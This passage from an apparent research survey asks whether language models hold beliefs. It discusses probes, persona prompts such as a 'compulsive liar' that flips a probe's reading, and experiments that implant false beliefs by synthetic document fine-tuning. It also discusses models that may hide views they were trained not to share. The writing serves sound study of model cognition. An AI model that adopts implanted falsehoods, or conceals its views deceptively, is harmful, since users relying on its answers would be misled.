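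The opinions of a single character can also be coherent. A pro-life columnist thinks that abortion is wrong, denies that it is permissible, and draws the expected conclusions about the law. A probe that tracked whether the columnist would agree with a statement would pass a coherence test on abortion as easily as one that tracked whether the statement was true. There is good reason to expect a base model to represent what the columnist would agree with, because this helps it predict text.

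Training a probe on labeled statements doesn't remove the problem. If the statements concern settled facts and the character is well informed, she will agree with nearly every statement labeled true. The two readings differ only on statements that the character gets wrong or that people dispute, and researchers leave those statements out of the training data.

Truth probes have improved since then. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear structure for truth in sufficiently large models, and that altering it changed whether a model treated a statement as true. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one for truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. This could explain why the early probes failed on negations. These results don't show whether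 the general direction reflects what is true or what the current speaker would accept. Testing that requires holding the statement fixed and changing the speaker.

### Preferences and a compulsive liar

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) changed the speaker, using a probe trained on preferences rather than truth. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to do, from a set of 6,000 that included math problems, fiction, coding and harmful requests. From the choices, they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more reliably the model picks that task over others. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the model's activations at the end of the task's text.

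On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Gilg and colleagues also changed Gemma's choices by shifting the activations for two tasks in opposite directions along the probe's direction. Gemma chose the first task about 1 percent of the time at one extreme and 99 percent at the other. They got no comparable effect on Qwen. This is some evidence that the direction meets the use condition in Gemma, though for preferences rather than beliefs.

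The same probe also separated true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues asked the models to say about 500 of each, all of which both models had judged correctly three times out of three. The true statements scored higher by about 1.9 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$) on Gemma and about 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement would score higher than a random false one about 91 percent of the time on Gemma.

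The researchers then told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar who found accuracy disgusting. The gap between the scores for true and false statements went from 1.9 to −1.84, so the false statements scored higher. A control character called Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences, reduced the gap but didn't reverse it.

The probe measures preference, so the reversal doesn't show that Gemma's beliefs had reversed. An honest assistant presumably prefers saying true things, and a compulsive liar prefers saying false ones. But a liar doesn't believe her lies, and she needs to keep track of the truth to avoid it. We would therefore expect the same reversal if Gemma still represented the same facts and only its preference about what to say had changed.

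Gilg and colleagues also tried first-person political statements, adapted from survey questions, with prompts that had the model play a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. On Qwen, the two prompts gave opposite readings. On Gemma, the two sides' statements had very different scores under the Democratic prompt and nearly equal scores under the Republican one, so the gap shrank but didn't clearly reverse. Here too, a high score would mean that the character likes making the statement, which for a sincere partisan is close to believing it but not the same.

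Some of these results may have a simpler explanation. Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate model that summarizes the content of a text as a list of numbers. The encoder doesn't choose between tasks, yet its probe separated true statements from false ones, and the two political sides from each other, about as well as the original probe did. Its scores for true and false statements also reversed when the prompt included an instruction to lie. A description of the text, including its instructions, may therefore be enough to produce a reversal like the liar's.

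A test with harmful requests is better evidence that the preference probe detects more than this. When Gemma played the assistant, the probe scored answers to harmless requests an average of 4.52 points higher than answers to matching harmful ones. When Gemma played a man who enjoys cruelty, the harmful answers scored 1.15 points higher. The encoder's gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01 but didn't reverse. On Qwen, the preference probe's gap also narrowed but didn't reverse.

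These experiments also bear on whether a single agent in the network is playing all the characters. A probe trained on the assistant's choices partly predicted the cruel character's choices, with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two characters' preferences were slightly opposed (a correlation of −0.15). The characters therefore seem to share some of the machinery that represents their preferences. If a single agent with its own preferences were playing them all, the probe's errors might lean toward those preferences whichever character it was applied to. Gilg and colleagues found that the errors leaned toward the character they had trained the probe on. Once they allowed for that, the errors leaned toward the assistant no more than toward several other characters, and they found no set of preferences that the errors clearly leaned toward for every character.

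This is some evidence against the shoggoth, but the test could only detect an attractor that resembled one of the seven characters in the study. It could have missed an agent with quite different preferences, or one with no preferences about tasks of this kind. The sharing may also have limits. When Gilg and colleagues made Qwen a sadist by training its weights instead of prompting it, probes for the assistant were almost useless for predicting the sadist's preferences, and vice versa.

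### Liberal and conservative characters

Other researchers have looked for political perspective directly. Kim, Evans and Schein report that large language models develop linear representations of it (*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*). *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) likewise describes probing research as showing that political perspective corresponds to roughly linear directions in a model's activations. One way to find such a direction is to give a model matching left-wing and right-wing statements and compare the activations they produce, as described in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025).

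Every view of GPT predicts a direction that represents which side a text is on, because a model needs that information to continue the text well. It is more useful to ask what happens to the model's representations of truth and morality when the perspective changes.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested Llama 3.1 8B with one-sentence instructions such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican." They recorded the model's activations for 9,493 common words and measured where each word fell between "liberal" and "conservative" and between "good" and "bad". With no instruction, the two measurements were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" under the liberal instruction (0.75), as were words nearer to "conservative" under the conservative instruction (0.79).

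Seven other models changed in similar ways. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained two much simpler programs, one on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones. The differences between these programs resembled the differences between the liberal and conservative versions of a model, with an average correlation of 0.64. A one-sentence instruction had moved the model's associations part of the way toward those it might have had if it had been trained only on text from one side.

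Kozlowski and colleagues then trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability, using only uncontroversial examples and giving the model no political instruction. One pair of moral examples was telling a supervisor that you are too sick to work when you are, and telling her so when you aren't. The three kinds of probe they used were 94 to 99 percent accurate on new factual statements and about 99 percent accurate on new moral examples. Accuracy on such examples stayed high under the political instructions, except that one of the truth probes fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative instruction.

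On controversial subjects, the outputs of the same probes depended on which character the model played. The moral examples were 300 first-person actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labor unions. Across all 30 topics, the median probability of "acceptable" for actions that conservatives would be expected to defend was between 3 and 21 percent, depending on the probe, when the model played a liberal, and between 67 and 97 percent when it played a conservative. The outputs of the truth probes shifted in the same way. When the model played a conservative, the median probability of "true" for controversial factual claims that liberals tend to accept was well below 50 percent on all three probes.

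These probes detected something closer to a record of what the current writer thinks than to the stable state a representationalist would need. Someone who holds the character view would expect this, and it also fits the continuation view, since the reading predicts which answer the model will give.

But this doesn't show that the network has no other state that a representationalist would count as a belief. Kozlowski and colleagues took their readings at the last token before the model's reply, where the activations have to contain whatever determines the reply. A debating coach about to speak for the conservative side would also have the conservative answer in mind, whatever the coach believed. When the model had no political instruction, the probes classified most of the liberal positions as true or acceptable, and the model's answers also leaned liberal. These liberal leanings could be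 the network's own opinion, which the conservative instruction overrode, or they could belong to the default assistant, which is also a character.

The steady results on uncontroversial facts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because liberals and conservatives agree on facts such as who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A probe that had learned what the current character accepts would have done just as well on these statements as one that had learned what is true.

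Comparing a character who is sincerely wrong with one who is lying could help show what a probe reads. Suppose a model plays a flat-earther who believes what he says, and then a liar who knows that the earth is round but says it is flat. A probe that reads what the character is about to say should mark "The earth is flat" as true for both, and one that reads what the character believes should mark it true only for the flat-earther. If a probe marked it false for both, and altering the state it reads changed what the model wrote as either character, that would be good evidence that the network has a belief of its own. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* suggests that much of what a model represents as true stays the same when it plays a character. But Kozlowski and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which directions for factuality reversed over a conversation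 as the model took on a role.

A steady reading would be harder to find and interpret for a claim about whether abortion is wrong. Researchers could train a probe on many characters at once, with labels that stay the same whoever is speaking, and Kozlowski and colleagues leave open that such a probe might work. But the labels would have to come from moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees. If the probe then favored one side on abortion, the result might reflect the network's opinion, or only a similarity between that side's wording and the wording of the uncontroversial examples.

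### From features to attitudes

We can find that the concepts "abortion" and "wrong" are both active in a network without knowing how the model relates them. Chalmers gives the example of "kill" and "humans", which would both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole sentence, we wouldn't know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these relations to a claim propositional attitudes.

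Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean working out a system's attitudes, not just its concepts, from its internal mechanisms and behavior. His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of what the system judges, wants and supposes. A log kept while GPT wrote the pro-life essay might contain "Judges: abortion is wrong", "Supposes: abortion is wrong", or "Judges: the writer of this essay thinks abortion is wrong". The essay could be the same word for word in all three cases, and most of the disagreement about GPT is over which entry would be correct.

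Nobody can write such a log yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each claim, and to do so they need to know when the claim is true. Feng and colleagues have gone a little further with probes that detect names and countries separately and then match them, which lets the researchers read off that Greg lives in Italy. But this method shows only what the model represents as being the case in a small, simple story. It can't yet distinguish judging from supposing, as we would need to do for the essays.

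Such a log would also record only what was active at the time. Chalmers distinguishes active judgments from standing beliefs, which a person keeps even while asleep. In a neural network, the judgments would be in the activations and the standing beliefs in the weights. If the log showed GPT judging abortion wrong in one essay and permissible in the other, he would say that it made different judgments at different times and had no stable belief. He compares such cases to Schwitzgebel's in-between believers, like Geraldine, and suggests that the system may have beliefs relative to a context.

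### Why internal evidence needs behavior

Friedman and Duede think researchers who look for beliefs inside networks rely too heavily on one kind of evidence. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A defense lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. She reasons from that assumption, keeps her other claims consistent with it, and lets it guide what she says, but she may not believe it.

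A state of acceptance could do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Friedman and Duede argue that we distinguish acceptance from belief by watching what happens when circumstances change. What a person accepts depends on the practical stakes, whereas what she believes should depend on the evidence and stay much the same across situations. Current probes are too crude to detect this difference. They are also poorly suited to detecting fragmented beliefs, which requires seeing which fragment guides the system in each situation.

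Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Somebody who studied an ostrich feather by itself would be unlikely to discover that birds fly. We have to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings before we can ask what the feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the available tools and the training, and seeing what the model does in each case.

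Herrmann and Levinstein start from nearly the opposite position. They doubt that we can find stable beliefs from a model's behavior alone, because a model does little except produce text, whereas researchers have complete access to its internal numbers. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires a belief-like state to affect behavior, and Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results. Behavioral studies have also had trouble separating a model's beliefs from the characters it plays and from its context, so more behavioral evidence seems unlikely to be enough without some idea of what causes the behavior.

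The difference between acceptance and belief is easiest to test on a factual claim. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a short story set in a United States where *Roe v. Wade* is still law. During the writing, a probe might well classify "*Roe* is still law" as true, and altering the internal state it detects might change the plot. The user then says she runs a clinic and asks whether it can legally stay open next week. If the assistant had accepted the claim only for the story, it should now base its answer on the 2022 ruling, and the probe's output should change too. If it tells her that *Roe* protects her clinic, the claim has become something more like a belief, and she could be harmed by relying on it.

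The same test is much harder to interpret for the claim that abortion is wrong. An assistant might write a pro-life essay, then turn neutral when the user says she is pregnant and asks what it really thinks. It may have accepted the essay's conclusion only while writing, or it may be following a developer's rule to stay neutral.

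## How training instils a belief or teaches neutrality

When an assistant declines to take a side on abortion, we don't know what its training put into the network, so we can't check whether a test for belief has given the right result. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing a claim and training a model on it themselves. They then know where the resulting state came from and can see which tests for belief it passes.

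### Training on documents that take a falsehood for granted

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. Here, another language model writes that text, which consists of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and research papers that all treat a false claim as common knowledge. The model being trained learns to predict these documents token by token, just as it learned from web pages in its first phase of training.

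Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method on 24 false claims, usually implanting one at a time in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They started each time from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. They then trained the model on 40,000 documents from that world, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. (Without the web pages and a special marker before each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.) The claims were of four kinds:

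- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- slightly earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

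Slocum and colleagues first tested generality, meaning whether a model used its implanted claim when nobody had asked about it. One model had learned that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The trained models generally reasoned from their implanted claims in such tasks, although they acted less consistently on the blatant falsehoods.

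Slocum and colleagues next tested how robust the implanted claims were. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", but this made only a small difference. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that relied on the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The models still endorsed most of the claims, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning, of up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't help a Qwen model reject its implanted claims either.

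Training instilled the blatant falsehoods less successfully. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would presumably put this model, like Geraldine, in between believing and not believing.

Treating robustness as an unqualified sign of belief is odd. Grace Helton requires that a believer be able to give up a belief when the evidence against it is strong, and being truthfully told that you have just been trained on a falsehood is quite good evidence. A model that keeps asserting the claim after being told this looks more like someone with a fixed idea. But the model had been trained on 40,000 documents that supported the claim, and a person who had read them all might not change her mind either.

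Finally, Slocum and colleagues examined the models' activations. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model. They then trained new probes, with some of these claims among the examples, to find any linear difference between the falsehoods and the truths that would carry over to a new subject. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of those about events after the training data ended and only two of the five about slightly earlier events.

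A probe that detects an implanted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. One of the probes relied partly on features that are active for hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some claims a little like suppositions. But the synthetic documents also contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject generally seems to leave such traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues used a model's activations to identify the subject it had been fine-tuned on. Implanted beliefs may therefore be easier to detect than beliefs a model acquired through ordinary training.

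### Training on first-person reactions

The documents in these experiments state the claim repeatedly. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on how a person with a certain belief reacts to everyday events, such as a late bus, and almost never named the belief.

Wu and colleagues took the beliefs they trained into models from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of depression, in which a few core beliefs about the self shape how a person reacts, what she notices and whether she tries. They used three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites. For each belief, they fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, on about 343 short replies to questions like "What went through your mind?"

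They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The models didn't write anything. Wu and colleagues calculated how probable each reply was, averaged over its tokens,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

and counted the reply with the highest score as the model's choice. Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token number $i$ after reading the situation, the question and the earlier part of the reply.

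The models had trained on questions about immediate reactions. The main analysis excluded those and used questions about other things, such as how the person copes or why she thinks an event happened. Before training, the models chose the reply expressing a given belief about 17 percent of the time on average. After training on that belief, they chose it 31 to 41 percent of the time. A general shift toward gloomy or cheerful replies explains only part of this increase. When the models chose a reply with the same tone as the trained belief, it expressed that belief 46 to 52 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing at random among the three replies with that tone.

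Training also affected tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues gave some of the models factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option, and looked at the questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model got right without that option. On these questions, a Qwen model trained to see itself as incapable gave "I don't know" a probability of 20.3 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the version trained to see itself as capable. The training replies contained no such quiz, and only four of the 343 "incapable" replies included the phrase "I don't know".

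This looks like a belief as a dispositionalist understands it, a cluster of tendencies that go together and reach well beyond the training text. But one check by Wu and colleagues weakens this interpretation. They measured how probable each reply was after the bare request "Say something" and subtracted this from the reply's score. In the Llama model they checked, the shift toward the trained belief fell from about 22 points to 6, and was hardly more specific than chance. So the questionnaire results for that model mostly reflect sentences that had become more probable whatever the question. A person who thinks she is incapable may also bring it up everywhere, but so would a system that had only learned a way of talking. The "I don't know" results are better evidence, since they are harder to attribute to the wording of the replies.

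These are beliefs about the speaker, so it is natural to ask whose they are. When Wu and colleagues replaced the instruction used in training with a standard assistant prompt or with none, the shift fell to between 44 and 88 percent of its original size. The training seems to have changed several of the network's characters at once, though not equally. (They use "belief" only for a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.)

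### Putting the belief in the prompt instead

A prompt can also get a model to act on a claim without changing any weights, as the pro-life opening does with GPT. If a prompt can reproduce everything that training does to a model, passing the tests above doesn't show that the model has stored a belief, because it may only be responding to its context.

Wu and colleagues compared training with prompting. They gave untrained models a sentence stating the belief, a short description of a person who held it, or that description with some of the training replies as examples. Across four tasks and four models, a prompt reproduced the effect of training in 14 of the 16 combinations, and for giving up on hard problems the best prompt often had two or three times the effect of training. Both exceptions were in one Qwen model, where training raised the probability of "I don't know" by 15.8 points and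 no prompt raised it by more than 2.2.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the effects on behavior come from the belief and don't depend on fine-tuning as such. Someone who holds the continuation view can say that training and prompting both make it likely that the writer doubts herself, and that the model predicts what such a person would write. The two methods differed in one analysis, which estimated how strongly the belief predicted the changes in the models' choices. When the analysis accounted for how similar each reply was to the training text, that effect almost vanished for the prompted models (from 0.28 to 0.02) but remained for the trained ones. This suggests that the prompt mainly favored replies that resembled the training text, while training had done something more general. But the analysis was exploratory, and its margin of error for the trained models was wide.

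Slocum and colleagues also compared prompts with training. They had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each false claim and kept the best one. On the generality tests, the prompted models did about as well as the trained ones. The ordinary truth probes also labeled most of the prompted claims true, much as one-sentence political instructions changed the readings of Kozlowski and colleagues' probes. But the prompted models often went back to the truth when they were told to reason from first principles or faced an opponent in a debate, while the trained models mostly kept to the false claim.

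So a response to context can spread across many tasks and still be shallow. To distinguish it from a stored belief, we have to remove the context or argue against the claim. Wu and colleagues removed the context, but they didn't test long conversations or replies to contrary evidence, so we don't know whether "I am incapable" would have persisted any better in their trained models than in the prompted ones.

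The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, because a page of text has to outweigh everything the model learned in training. A reasonable person who reads in a note that cakes bake at 450°F might accept it for a while and drop it as soon as somebody objects, but we wouldn't conclude that she never believed it.

It would help to know how the model treats the claim before anyone objects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false claims in a marked part of the prompt and counted how often a small Qwen model acted on a claim as if it were its own knowledge. The original model did so only 9 percent of the time on simple questions. When it went along with a claim, it nearly always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt, which is closer to supposing than to asserting. They also translated activations from the middle of the network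 into words. In the original model, words like "false" and "wrong" came up far more often when the prompt contained a false claim. (For this comparison, the model was processing answers that another version had written, because it seldom wrote such answers itself.)

Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in the prompt for each document. After training on ten thousand claims, the model treated new claims in the prompt as its own knowledge 86 percent of the time, and the signs of disbelief in its activations largely disappeared. It still gave up these claims more easily under pressure than a model trained on them directly. But the weights held nothing that supported the new claims, so a state that comes entirely from the context can look much like a belief. That state would presumably end with the conversation,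 as a belief about when somebody's flight leaves might.

GPT's pro-life essay resembles the ordinary prompted cases more than the trained ones. The conclusion that abortion is wrong affects everything in the essay but disappears when the opening changes.

### From facts to values

Slocum and colleagues used only factual claims, and they say their method still has to be tried on moral beliefs. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* provides a closer comparison with abortion. It reports fine-tuning models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' answers shifted less on questions further from those conversations, but the training still affected the results of a separate test of gender bias. The models could have acquired a political outlook with limited reach, or they could have learned how liberals or conservatives talk and applied this less as the subject changed.

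Documents can also affect what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave. They then trained the models as assistants, using the same examples for each. Models trained on documents about different specs could end up with different values.

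This matters for deployed assistants because developers train them on this kind of material. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write synthetic training data. If some of that data describes Claude as neutral on abortion, Claude could have learned that it is neutral, as well as how to answer neutrally.

### How assistants learned to decline

ChatGPT used to answer political questions more freely. *AI in the Gray* (Ghafouri, 2023) recounts that the researcher David Rozado gave the December 2022 version 15 political tests and got libertarian and left-leaning answers. When Ghafouri and his colleagues repeated the experiment on later versions, the models increasingly refused to choose. Asked whether protectionism is sometimes necessary, GPT-3.5-Turbo replied that it did "not have personal opinions or beliefs" and then summarized what economists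 say on each side.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model to answer differently, not that the model had lost its opinions within a few months. So Ghafouri and his colleagues stopped asking for the model's position and counted the arguments it gave for each side. The numbers were nearly equal on economic questions, but on social questions the model gave more libertarian arguments than authoritarian ones. Some of the earlier lean may have survived in its choice of arguments, or its training text may just contain more libertarian arguments.

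Anthropic's approach is different because it allows that Claude may have a view. The constitution, as of June 2026, names abortion as a subject on which Claude should by default show "professional reticence", which means it can discuss the arguments but shouldn't share a personal opinion. Claude is meant to be cautious about its own views in general, partly because it talks to so many people that nudging them toward those views could have an outsized effect on society.

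Anthropic also wants this reticence to be honest. Claude may keep an opinion to itself, but it should basically never lie, and giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy counts as "epistemic cowardice". If Claude did have an opinion about abortion, it should presumably say that it would rather not share it, instead of saying what GPT-3.5-Turbo said. A rule about what to do with opinions isn't evidence that Claude has any.

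A company that builds a product on Claude can turn off its default of balanced answers, for instance to give students one-sided material for debate practice. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), customers who use Claude through its programming interface can also configure it to reflect their own values. If one of them had Claude say that abortion is wrong, we'd learn about the customer's values but not whether Claude had been holding back a view.

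According to the same post, Anthropic has trained its models since early 2024 partly by rewarding replies that are closer to a set of first-person statements. One statement says that on subjects such as abortion rights, "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". In another, the model says it tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as a conservative or a liberal. Someone with strong political views can make the same effort, as a judge might.

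Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such training may teach a model more than the replies themselves. A model that learns to write that reasonable people disagree about abortion might begin to treat the question as open in its other work, which would be close to suspending judgement. It might instead learn only when not to give an opinion.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. An earlier version of the Spec, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, tells the assistant to represent significant viewpoints fairly "without imposing an editorial stance". The same rule appears in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, next to one that tells the assistant to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Both are "user"-level rules, so a user can ask for something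 else. An assistant can follow both rules whether or not it has an opinion.

### What an even-handedness score measures

Anthropic tests its models with pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Its 2025 evaluation used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

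The scores on the first measure were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Opus acknowledged an opposing view in 46 percent of its replies and refused 5 percent of requests. Sonnet acknowledged one in 35 percent of its replies and refused 3 percent of requests. All of these models have since had successors.

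A Claude model was the grader, but its judgments of even-handedness matched GPT-5's on 92 percent of a sample, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. The differences in setup are a bigger problem, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed and GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic also tested only single replies, mostly on American politics, so the scores don't measure what happens when a user spends an hour pressing for an answer. In Timoneda's study, a user's politics sometimes affected whether Claude answered at all.

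The scores mostly measure how well a model argues each side, so they provide about as little evidence about belief as comparing GPT's two essays does. A firmly pro-choice debating coach could score 97 percent, and so could a model that has no beliefs.

### Three reasons for presenting both sides

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether abortion is wrong, and it sets out the main arguments on each side without endorsing either. It may have no view, it may have considered the question and suspended judgement, or it may have a view that it was trained not to disclose.

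Training also affects how a model answers when asked whether it has no opinion or is withholding one. GPT-3.5-Turbo responded that it had no opinions, and a model trained on Anthropic's statements is likely to respond that offering one isn't its place. Each developer could probably have trained its model to give the other's answer. Sutradhar and Roger ran into a similar problem when they rewarded their model for not mentioning that a claim came from the prompt. The model mentioned this less often, but they warn that the reward made their measure of belief harder to trust, because they had trained the model directly against that measure.

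An assistant's report that it has suspended judgement could still be true. We can't tell from the report whether it is, because a model with a hidden view and the same training would probably produce the same one.

Researchers could create the three cases deliberately. They could invent a moral dispute that appears in no model's training data and use synthetic documents to give one copy of a model a firm view on it. They could give a second copy the arguments on both sides and documents that treat the question as unsettled, and give a third only the fact that the dispute exists. Then they would train all three to present both sides and decline to choose. If a probe, or the way each copy graded essays on the dispute, could identify the copy with the hidden view, the same test would be worth trying on abortion. If nothing could, there would be little point in asking whether an assistant that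 declines to take a side on abortion has a hidden view.
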